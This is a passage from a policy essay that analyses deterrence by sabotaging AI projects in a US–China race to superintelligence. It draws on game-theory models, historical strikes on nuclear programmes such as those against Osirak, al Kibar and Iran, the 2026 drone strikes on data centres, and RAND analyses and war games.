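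The threat of attack can also make a state choose a more dangerous project. Suppose it can run a careful project that takes a year and has a 5% chance of disaster, such as losing control of the AI, or a hasty one that takes six months and has a 25% chance. Without any threat, the careful project is better, since it succeeds 95% of the time instead of 75%.

Now suppose that a rival is ready to stop the project if it finds out in time. With the earlier figures for spies who need three months' notice, the rival would stop the careful project 70% of the time and the hasty one 33% of the time. The careful project would succeed only about 29% of the time, and the hasty one about 50%. A state determined to go ahead would therefore hurry, and the chance of disaster would rise from 5% to 17%, even after allowing for the projects the rival stops. A threat strong enough to prevent both projects would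 avoid this, but a weaker threat might be worse than no threat at all.

Tan gives a further reason for haste by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. In Tan's model of the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(cost of attacking + chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation) / chance of disarming the rival

If a state loses 1 unit by attacking, retaliation would do 100 units of damage, and the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the rival, then attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 12 units. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, the prize has to be worth more than 112. More destructive weapons therefore make each side more willing to wait. Tan argues that nothing comparable restrains a state in an AGI race, because it faces no second strike and waiting does not stop its rival from causing a catastrophe.

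MAIM is meant to supply the missing penalty. But the penalty applies mainly while the project is unfinished, so a state can reduce its exposure by finishing sooner. A state in a nuclear standoff cannot reduce its exposure to retaliation this way, because retaliation comes after the attack.

A threat could also slow a race down. If each side races only because it expects the other to, a state that believes the threat will hold back its rival has less need to hurry. This fits a trust dilemma, in which, as in Schelling's game, each side likes mutual restraint best and abandons it only out of fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that treats the AI race as a trust dilemma, because racing itself raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that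 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and suggests that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" may be among the alternatives to racing.

If the race is a trust dilemma, a threat of attack that both sides believe in might calm it. But if each side thinks the other can evade it, the threat would intensify the race, because each would expect its rival to be working in secret.

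### The hair-trigger argument

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller warned that under MAIM, nobody could tell when a rival's project had become critically dangerous, so each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Misperceptions would multiply, they wrote, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Each superpower was fairly safe in the Cold War because its rival could not strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

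Automation could leave even less time to reconsider. Arnold mentions in passing that a government's sabotage plans might already be set to activate automatically in response to an alarm. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would encourage states to automate nuclear launch decisions as well, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. An automated system would not act out of fear, but it might also miss something that a human officer would recognise as odd.

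Schelling's own work offers a partial defence of the hair trigger. A government may be unable to convince its rival that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a data centre, but it can take a smaller step, such as sabotage, that might lead to a war neither side wants. Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved slope on which a person might slip, and argues that this shared risk can intimidate a rival more than a threat the rival doesn't believe. On this view, states would fear MAIM's milder attacks partly because they could escalate out of control.

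The rival must be able to end the danger, however. Schelling distinguishes threats meant to keep someone from starting something from "compellent" threats, which are meant to make someone act or stop and often involve keeping up the pressure until the other side gives in. Sabotage against an AI project already under way is compellent. If it creates a 1% risk of war each week, the total risk is about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year, so the rival has to stop quickly for the risk to stay low.

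A state that wants the sabotage to end also has to show that it has stopped the research. This is harder than showing that an army has withdrawn, because a laboratory that ends secret research looks much the same from outside. If the state never started the research, it has nothing to stop, and the sabotage may continue whatever it does.

### The same race without a declared threat

Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM. Without MAIM, they expect a "default regime of unstructured preemption". They suggest, for example, that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

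They are right about the motive. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the risks of the race, and that risk requires only that states believe AGI would bring world domination. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a side that thinks, "rightly or wrongly", that it is losing might respond in extreme ways. Frelinger and Mueller, who prefer resilience to threats, also trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

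But a shared motive does not make the two situations equally dangerous. The right comparison is between a race with a declared threat and the same race without one. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast MAIM with an "opaque, heavily hardened" race, which favors MAIM too much because a race without it need not be that bad. Critics make the opposite mistake if they compare MAIM with the present calm. Mazarr says that neither side seems to be thinking about pre-emption so far, but this could change as AI improves, even without MAIM.

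A declared threat could make the race safer in a way its critics tend to overlook, because a government that has prepared its response can wait longer for better evidence. In the earlier waiting example, a government that needed three months to investigate and strike could wait as long as it expected its rival to need more than about ten months. If it needed only one month, that threshold would fall to a little over three months. Clear warnings might also persuade some states not to race.

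A declared threat gives the rival a reason to hide, hurry or prepare a response, and the government that made the threat may feel bound to carry it out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that a modelled race is less stable when pre-emptive strikes are possible.

An invented example shows what the argument turns on:

| | No declared threat | Declared threat |
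|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state races | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of an attack if it races | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of an attack if it does not | 1% | 5% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 9.1% | 10% |

Here the threat prevents almost half of all races but still makes an attack slightly more likely, because more states are innocent and each innocent state is more likely to be attacked. If the chance of attacking an innocent state rose only to 2%, the overall chance of an attack would fall to 8.5%. Hendrycks and Khoja could also fairly point out that fewer races mean less risk of domination or an uncontrolled superintelligence, which might be worth a small increase in the risk of attack.

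Their reply is strongest when both governments already see a rival's superintelligence as a mortal danger, because a declaration would then add little fear and might bring some order. Earlier, it could teach officials to see data centres as targets sooner than they otherwise would. The forecast in Time that MAIM will become the default regime is a weak argument for announcing a threat. A better argument for announcing one early is that rivals cannot work out an escalation ladder in the middle of a crisis. If AI research is accelerating as fast as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, rivals may have little time between when a threat would cause needless alarm and when it would be too late to discuss one.

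## What happened when states attacked weapons programmes they could not see clearly?

Since the 1940s, governments have had to decide whether to attack nuclear programmes they could see only in part. In several cases, inspectors or captured records later showed whether the attacker had been right.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks by states since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had begun for other reasons. Horschig lists preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* and finds that they have generally become more common.

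Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Counting only the attacks would make governments seem more willing to attack than they are. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The study finds that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation generally did not deter attackers. But the retaliation they risked was almost always conventional, so this finding may not apply to an attack on a nuclear power.

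In the first case on record, the Allies partly misjudged the programme they were attacking. Between 1942 and 1944, they repeatedly attacked a Norwegian heavy-water plant that they thought was the main bottleneck in Germany's bomb project. One bombing raid set production back by a few months. After the war, they learned that Germany had never got a reactor working. The mistake did not start a war because the Allies were already fighting Germany.

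### Osirak and the programme Israel did not see

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Israel knew exactly where the reactor was, because France had sold it to Iraq openly and international inspectors had access to it. Saddam Hussein's plans for it were much less certain. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would have used it to make three, four or five bombs. The reactor had not yet started, and Fuhrmann judges that Iraq was not on the verge of building a weapon.

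Israel had reason to act that summer, before the reactor started up. Bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Scholars still dispute whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq then built a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which did not depend on a French reactor, and Western intelligence missed most of it for the rest of the decade. One of Iraq's methods used giant magnets to separate uranium. Few analysts were looking for this method because the United States had dropped it as inefficient after using it for its first uranium bomb.

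In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed the Iraqi nuclear sites it knew about. Fuhrmann writes that some facilities escaped partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Inspectors uncovered the rest of the programme only after Iraq lost the war.

Israel was right about Saddam's ambitions but probably wrong about how close he was to a bomb, and its successful attack did not help anyone see what he did next. A state that lost its largest data centre might similarly turn to less efficient methods that were easier to hide.

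### Syria's reactor and the photographs from inside

The Israeli attack on Syria in September 2007 comes closest to a clean success. Syria was secretly building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. The site looked like a plain, boxy building from above, but photographs taken inside convinced Israel and the United States that it held a reactor.

Even then, the two governments reached different conclusions. American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the site, and later wrote that attacking without warning "would create severe blowback". Israel attacked alone before the reactor could start. International inspectors later concluded that the building had very likely been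 a reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another.

Israel's raid on Syria did not lead to escalation. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone, a professor at the US Military Academy, said that Israel had offered to stay quiet about the raid if Syria did the same. He had studied 2,500 years of preventive attacks and found only one other attacker, Rome, that escaped later escalation, and Rome had destroyed Carthage completely. In most cases, an attack that succeeded militarily still left the attacker with a more hostile and vengeful rival. Some of those rivals might have become more hostile anyway, so the pattern does not prove that the attacks caused the hostility, but it is a reason not to judge a strike only by its immediate damage.

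### Iraq in 2003, the clearest false alarm

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, but David Lake wrote on Duck of Minerva that everyone in the administration was convinced. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

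The attacks of 11 September 2001, rather than any new Iraqi advance, help explain why the war came in 2003. They had made American leaders much less willing to tolerate a possible danger. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of an active nuclear programme before the invasion cut their work short. An earlier failure also contributed. American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991 and were determined not to do so again, so they tended to interpret a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes well.

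Saddam was evasive partly because he wanted to deter Iran and a revolt at home. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, adds that he feared inspectors would record where his conventional weapons were and that his enemies would use the information. Schram still finds it puzzling that Saddam would risk a war he was certain to lose, and suggests that a much smaller attack helps explain it. In December 1998, after Iraq had turned inspectors away, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Saddam may have concluded that the usual punishment for obstruction was a few days of bombing.

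Schram calls such limited attacks "hassling" and models a state that is unsure how far it can go before its rival hassles it or goes to war. If the rival is good at hassling, the state may expect hassling instead of war and so take bigger risks.

Here is how this could happen, using invented numbers. Suppose a government values obstruction at 5 and would lose 100 in an invasion and 2 in a brief bombing. If its enemy has no good way to carry out limited strikes, and obstruction brings a 10% chance of invasion, the expected loss is 10 and the government should cooperate. If the enemy is good at limited strikes, obstruction might bring a 50% chance of bombing and a 2% chance of invasion. The expected loss falls to 3, so the government obstructs and runs the 2% risk of invasion.

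This reading of Saddam's behaviour is plausible but not established. It fits his decision to let inspectors back in when an invasion looked likely, although by then Washington had stopped believing him. It is also a problem for MAIM, because a developing state that expected only mild sabotage might carry on, and might not notice when its rival became willing to do something worse.

### Iran before the attack of June 2025

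Israel and the United States disagreed about Iran even though they saw much of the same evidence. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes reports that by March 2024 both had found new Iranian computer modelling and experiments that could shorten the path to a crude bomb. American officials still held that Iran had not resumed work on a weapon. Israeli officials grew more worried, especially after they failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. That failure made them more afraid of missing another threat, as an earlier missed warning had done to officials in Washington before 2003.

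BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* says that Israeli military intelligence reported in January 2025 that Iran had reassembled a secret "weapon group" of scientists. By June, Israel was claiming that Iran had reached a "point of no return", according to The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*. *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) quotes the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, who had testified in March that the United States believed Iran was not building a weapon and its supreme leader had not authorised one. Israel showed American officials evidence of research on an explosive trigger, but they were not convinced that Iran had decided to build a bomb, according to *Israel Built Its Case for War with Iran on New Intelligence* (Ward, Seligman and Volz, 2025).

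Both accounts treated the research as real but differed on what Iran's leaders intended. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that they were quietly moving closer to a weapon without rushing to build one, because they thought that flaunting the programme would invite an attack. This progress alarmed Israel but was too ambiguous to persuade the Americans. Being close to a bomb did not protect Iran, which became less secure from 2023 to 2025 as its nuclear capability grew.

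Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Senior Israeli officials had said privately by March that they would attack by June at the latest, according to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, so the date did not depend on a last-minute discovery. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences the previous October, and an attack would be harder once Iran had repaired them.

### How far the strikes set Iran back

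The United States joined the campaign, and the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The estimates below come from Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), the BESA Center, a CNN report summarised by Ynetnews, and Hall and Schneid's *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (2026).

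| When | Whose estimate | Time Iran needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Israeli intelligence | A few months for a device it could test |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence | 3 to 6 months for a bomb |
| June 2025 | US assessments reported by CNN | Up to 3 years to build and deliver a bomb |
| After the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence | 9 to 12 months for a bomb |
| March 2026 | President Trump | 2 weeks, had the US not attacked |
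| May 2026 | US intelligence | Still 9 to 12 months |

Some of the differences come from how success is defined. News-Press NOW's *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (2025) explains that Iran might have made a crude weapon within months of deciding to, but would have needed much longer to build a working delivery system. People who disagree about what counts as a decisive AI capability would have the same problem, and they would have less physics to base their estimates on.

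By American estimates, the strikes gained about six months, which is also Delaney's minimum for an effective attack on an AI project. But those months are time Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, and the estimate stayed the same for almost a year because Iran did not appear to be moving towards one. AI companies are already working as fast as they can, so a six-month delay would last only six months.

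On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. In written testimony in March, Gabbard said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the earlier strikes. She left that passage out when reading the statement aloud, and told senators that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent. According to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026), she also described Iran at the hearing as trying to recover from the damage and still intending to rebuild. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

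If the two-week claim was sincere, it was a false alarm that better spying would not have prevented, because the government's own intelligence agencies did not share it. The war also had other aims. Two months of fighting did not change the estimate, partly because American aircraft mostly hit targets unrelated to the nuclear programme and partly because Iran's enriched uranium was probably too deep underground to bomb.

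Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that the killings had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work, because "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". States targeted nuclear scientists before Iran had a programme. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a dataset showing that at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes. AI research may be less vulnerable to such losses, because many companies employ people who know similar methods.

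### What the attackers could no longer see

The strikes also made Iran's programme much harder to observe. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it the next day, but the bombing began on the morning of the planned visit. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

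Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that by November 2026 they had not been able to check it since the strikes and had inspected only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station.

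Iran said it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. Murphy (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026) reports that the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may have something to hide, but a government that expects another attack also has an innocent reason not to show where its surviving equipment is.

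Iran had inspectors before the attack and shut them out of the bombed sites afterwards, which is evidence against the hope that a threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspection. Saddam Hussein did readmit inspectors under threat in 2002, but he did so to avoid an invasion. A state that has already been attacked may see less to gain.

### China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994

The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann records that the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and using tactical nuclear weapons. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

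The American estimate of China's nuclear programme was poor. In August 1964, American intelligence had recognised the test site from satellite photographs but thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because China did not seem to have enough material for a bomb. China exploded one on 16 October. Analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium and had not realised that a plant they already knew about was producing enough enriched uranium.

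The missed warning mattered less than Kennedy had feared. China did not use its bomb to dominate Asia, and within a decade it was cooperating with the United States against the Soviet Union. Restraint worked because a few Chinese bombs were not decisive against a much stronger nuclear power. The case is reassuring about AI only if, as Fearon assumes, a rival's first superintelligence would not be decisive either.

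The crisis over North Korea began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities in its account of its nuclear work. By 1994, American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but could not be sure. The defence secretary, William Perry, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". President Bill Clinton rejected an attack, partly because of the losses it could cause in South Korea, and reached a deal that froze plutonium production.

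The 1994 freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme lasted about eight years, much longer than the delay caused by the 2025 bombing of Iran. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and now has dozens. Nobody outside the country knows whether an attack in 1994 would have prevented this or started a war that killed many people.

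In both cases, leaders based their decision more on the consequences they expected from an attack than on the accuracy of their intelligence. That helps explain why leaders with doubtful estimates held back in 1964 and 1994 while others attacked in 2003.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot's mistake

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The incident had nothing to do with AI progress, but it shows how a mistake about a rival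 can spread.

The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the error. The account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, one of whom said the report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

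*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) presents the episode as a more concrete danger than the rogue AI that worries the industry. A boarding would not necessarily have led to war. Still, analysts trying to follow a rival's AI research would have to read a huge amount of technical material and would have good reason to let AI summarise it. If several agencies used the same model, they might make the same mistake and take their agreement for confirmation.

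Officials caught this error because they could go back to intelligence about a particular cargo. A report that a laboratory had automated its research would be harder to check, because even people working there might disagree about whether it was true.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. This was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon told Fortune that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power (*Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). They knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. Amazon designs the zones so that one can fail without taking down the others, but a military attacker can hit several at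 once.

Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted Amazon's Bahrain data center because it supported the American military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). The American military does use Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its work, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes. Iran probably could not tell whether the strikes had affected that work.

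A state that attacked an AI project would have the same problem, and would have to decide whether to attack again without knowing what the first attack had achieved.

The strikes are evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but not that MAIM would work. Iran was already at war, and the data centres served ordinary customers in small countries without nuclear weapons. The strikes therefore did not test how the United States would respond to an attack on an AI laboratory on its own soil.

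### How data centres differ from reactors

The attackers in these cases usually knew what the main facility was, but they were much less sure what its owner intended and what else was hidden. A state that can see a rival's data centres but not the research inside is in roughly the same position, although nuclear programmes are easier to judge in some ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a reactor has to start before it can make plutonium, so Israel could use the start-up of Osirak and al Kibar as a deadline. A data centre offers no such deadline, because it may run for years before anyone uses it for dangerous research.

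Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, so a single successful strike could do a lot of damage. Iran could at most hide its uranium, whereas an AI developer can copy its model to other sites.

Other differences make data centres easier to attack. Bombing one does not risk spreading radiation, and although a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear plants, no comparable rule singles out data centres. Attackers can also use quiet sabotage, which Silverstone thinks is less likely to provoke revenge than an open strike. He says the Stuxnet worm set Iran's enrichment back by several years, which is hard to reconcile with Abecassis's figure of about 11% of the centrifuges within its reach.

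The most important difference is that almost none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann adds that all the non-nuclear states that suffered these attacks were undemocratic, so a Chinese strike on American data centres would be unusual in both respects. Two attacks on Israel are partial exceptions. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in 1991 and missed. In 2026, Reuters reported, Iran struck the town of Dimona in what Iranian state television called retaliation for an attack on Iran's own site at Natanz. Israel did not answer either attack with nuclear weapons. But both attacks came during a war, and neither was a serious attempt to stop Israel from gaining a capability it was about to acquire.

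The Soviet Union's decision in 1969 is a closer match. During a border conflict with China, which already had a small nuclear arsenal, it seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities and sounded out the United States about its likely reaction. It did not attack. Fear of Chinese retaliation was probably only one reason, since the United States also discouraged an attack. China then had very few bombs and could barely reach Soviet cities, whereas it now has hundreds of warheads and the United States has thousands.

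## What have models and war games of an AI race found?

No nuclear power has yet attacked another's AI project, so researchers use theory, simple games and role-playing exercises to study what might happen in an AI race. RAND has produced most of this work. Very little of it deals directly with a state that cannot observe its rival's progress.

### Would the leader or the laggard attack?

In a working paper from May 2025, Burdette and Demelash asked whether a race to AGI would tempt states into preventive war. They built a framework of variables that make such a war more or less likely and applied it to three scenarios. RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its four main variables:

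- what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects
- how well the various preventive measures would work
- how much they would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, including a rival that makes excessive demands once it is stronger

Visibility affects at least the first two items on the list, though it is not listed itself. A state that can't follow its rival's research can't tell when power will shift or whether an attack would hit the work that matters.

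Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They find it more likely that a country with a monopoly on AGI would attack a rival that is catching up than that a country that is behind would attack the leader to prevent a monopoly, as it would under MAIM. Visibility may partly explain the difference. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and roughly what a rival needs to match it, while a state that is behind has to judge a capability that nobody has yet.

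This is a problem for MAIM but doesn't refute it. A low probability of war could mean that nobody would dare to carry out the threat, but it could also mean that the threat keeps everyone from racing, since a threat that works perfectly never leads to an attack.

The working paper compares the chances of preventive "war" in the two cases. The revised version keeps the finding but says that war is unlikely and compares the chances of preventive "attacks" instead. This wording allows for an attack that does not become a war, which is what MAIM's supporters hope sabotage would be.

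According to the revised version, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches it first. Leaders who also thought they could use force without starting a general war might risk an attack. Clark adds that an attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because countries that are behind will think they have time to catch up.

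Clark sees an uncomfortable choice for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack, but few people would want to withhold that from them. Delaney's list of steps for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race includes making China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash's conditions suggest that this could backfire. A threat to attack a data centre is believable only if the government making it thinks AI could be decisive, and a government that thinks so is also more likely to attack by mistake.

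### Root's games of mutual sabotage

Root models the race as a series of games between the United States and China, adding complications one at a time. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Some invented growth rates show how this can happen. Each cell gives American growth first, then Chinese growth, in per cent a year.

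| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gains one point by sabotaging China, whether China cooperates or sabotages. China is in the same position, so both sabotage and end up at 1% when they could have had 4%.

In this game sabotage happens, but it does not deter anyone. The countries choose at the same time, so neither can threaten to attack only if the other does something forbidden. Each expects sabotage whatever it does, so it gains nothing from restraint. MAIM needs a conditional threat, which requires a state to see what its rival has done before deciding whether to attack.

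Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Suppose a country that sabotages a cooperative rival also has a 10% chance of developing a weapon that gains it 20 points at its rival's expense. On average, the saboteur now gets 7 points and the victim gets −2. The reward for betraying a cooperative rival rises from one point to three, and so does the penalty for being the only one to cooperate.

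Root finds that repeated interaction makes the rivalry worse. This is a little surprising because, in the standard theory, players who meet repeatedly can deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate later. One possible reason is that advantages build up. A country that grows at 5% a year while its rival does not grow at all will be 63% larger relative to that rival after ten years, and by then the rival may be too weak to retaliate. The option of a pre-emptive strike makes the race even less stable.

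Only the last complication helps. Root adds risks to both countries that accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. These risks could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate against proliferation. In the opening example, suppose that any sabotage also brings a shared loss of 3 points. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival then gets 2 points instead of 5, so it does better to cooperate and get 4. But if it expects the rival to sabotage, it should still sabotage too.

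The complications Root adds do not include uncertainty about the rival's progress. The games are therefore better evidence of what rivals want to do to each other than of whether they would know when to do it.

### How dangerous does haste have to be?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out how large a shared risk has to be before restraint makes sense. In their model, two countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or to hurry at the expense of safety. Exactly one country develops it first and receives a benefit, *A*. The other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting the technology later.

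If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either hurries, both lose *c*, which covers catastrophes that haste makes more likely, such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

The payoffs below are for one of the two countries, using the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 30%.

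| Who hurries | Payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 56 |
| Only its rival | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 24 |
| Both | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 50 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, hurrying is better whatever the rival does, and both countries end up with 50 instead of 60. When *c* is 20, a country that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too. Abraham and colleagues show that the change comes when *c* is equal to

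*g* = (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

which is the expected gain from hurrying while the rival does not. Here *g* is 16. If *c* is smaller, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, though both countries prefer restraint.

A country cannot attack in this model, but *c* includes the risk of war, so a threat of attack can be represented as an increase in *c*. Suppose *c* would otherwise be 10 and an attack would lead to a conflict in which each country lost 20. Hurrying would then have to provoke an attack at least 30% of the time for *c* to reach 16. A rival that detected hurrying less often than that could not change the game, however willing it was to attack.

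### How much trust does restraint need?

The two countries in the model choose without knowing each other's choice, but they have the same information about the benefits, risks and odds, and they judge them the same way. Abraham and colleagues say future work could add, among other things, incomplete information and differing perceptions.

Their payoffs can still be used to ask how sure a country must be of its rival before it holds back. In the coordination game, restraint is the better choice if

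chance that the rival is careful > *g* / *c*

With *c* at 20, a country has to be 80% sure. The threshold falls to 40% with *c* at 40, and to 10% with *c* at 160. A larger shared danger therefore makes restraint easier for a country that cannot see well. It has the opposite effect on a government deciding whether to strike, because it justifies attacking on weaker evidence. A leader who greatly fears superintelligence might sensibly slow down at home and also bomb a rival on weak evidence.

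A bigger prize makes restraint less likely. If *A* rises from 100 to 200 while *c* stays at 40, the country has to be 90% sure before it holds back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In the meantime, they earn returns from ordinary AI. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Each country earns *C* per round if both are careful and *D* if both hurry, and a country that hurries alone earns *F*. Suppose that both promise to be careful, and that if either breaks the promise, both will hurry from then on. The promise holds if

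*c* + *p*/(1 − *p*) × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × (*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a country would lose by breaking the promise, and the right side is what it would gain before its rival responded. Suppose *c* = 10, *g* = 16, *C* = 3, *D* = 2 and *F* = 5, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The left side is then 19 and the right side is 4.3, so both countries stay careful, although they would race if they chose only once.

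This result depends on each country noticing a broken promise after one round. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment is useless unless countries can detect cheating. With the same numbers, cheating becomes worthwhile for a country that can hide it for six rounds. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in each round, hiding it for three rounds is enough. So a monitoring system that is fast enough when AGI is remote may be too slow when AGI is close.

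The model treats each country as a single player that controls its companies. Delaney, who makes the same simplification, thinks it fits China somewhat better than the United States, where private firms make many of the important decisions.

### What happens when people play it out

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI, and a facilitator decides what their moves achieve. Abecassis describes two of these exercises in his essay for MIRI, Superintelligence Rising and one based on the AI 2027 forecast. The players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation was stable. Abecassis had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development, though he admits that this is a limited sample.

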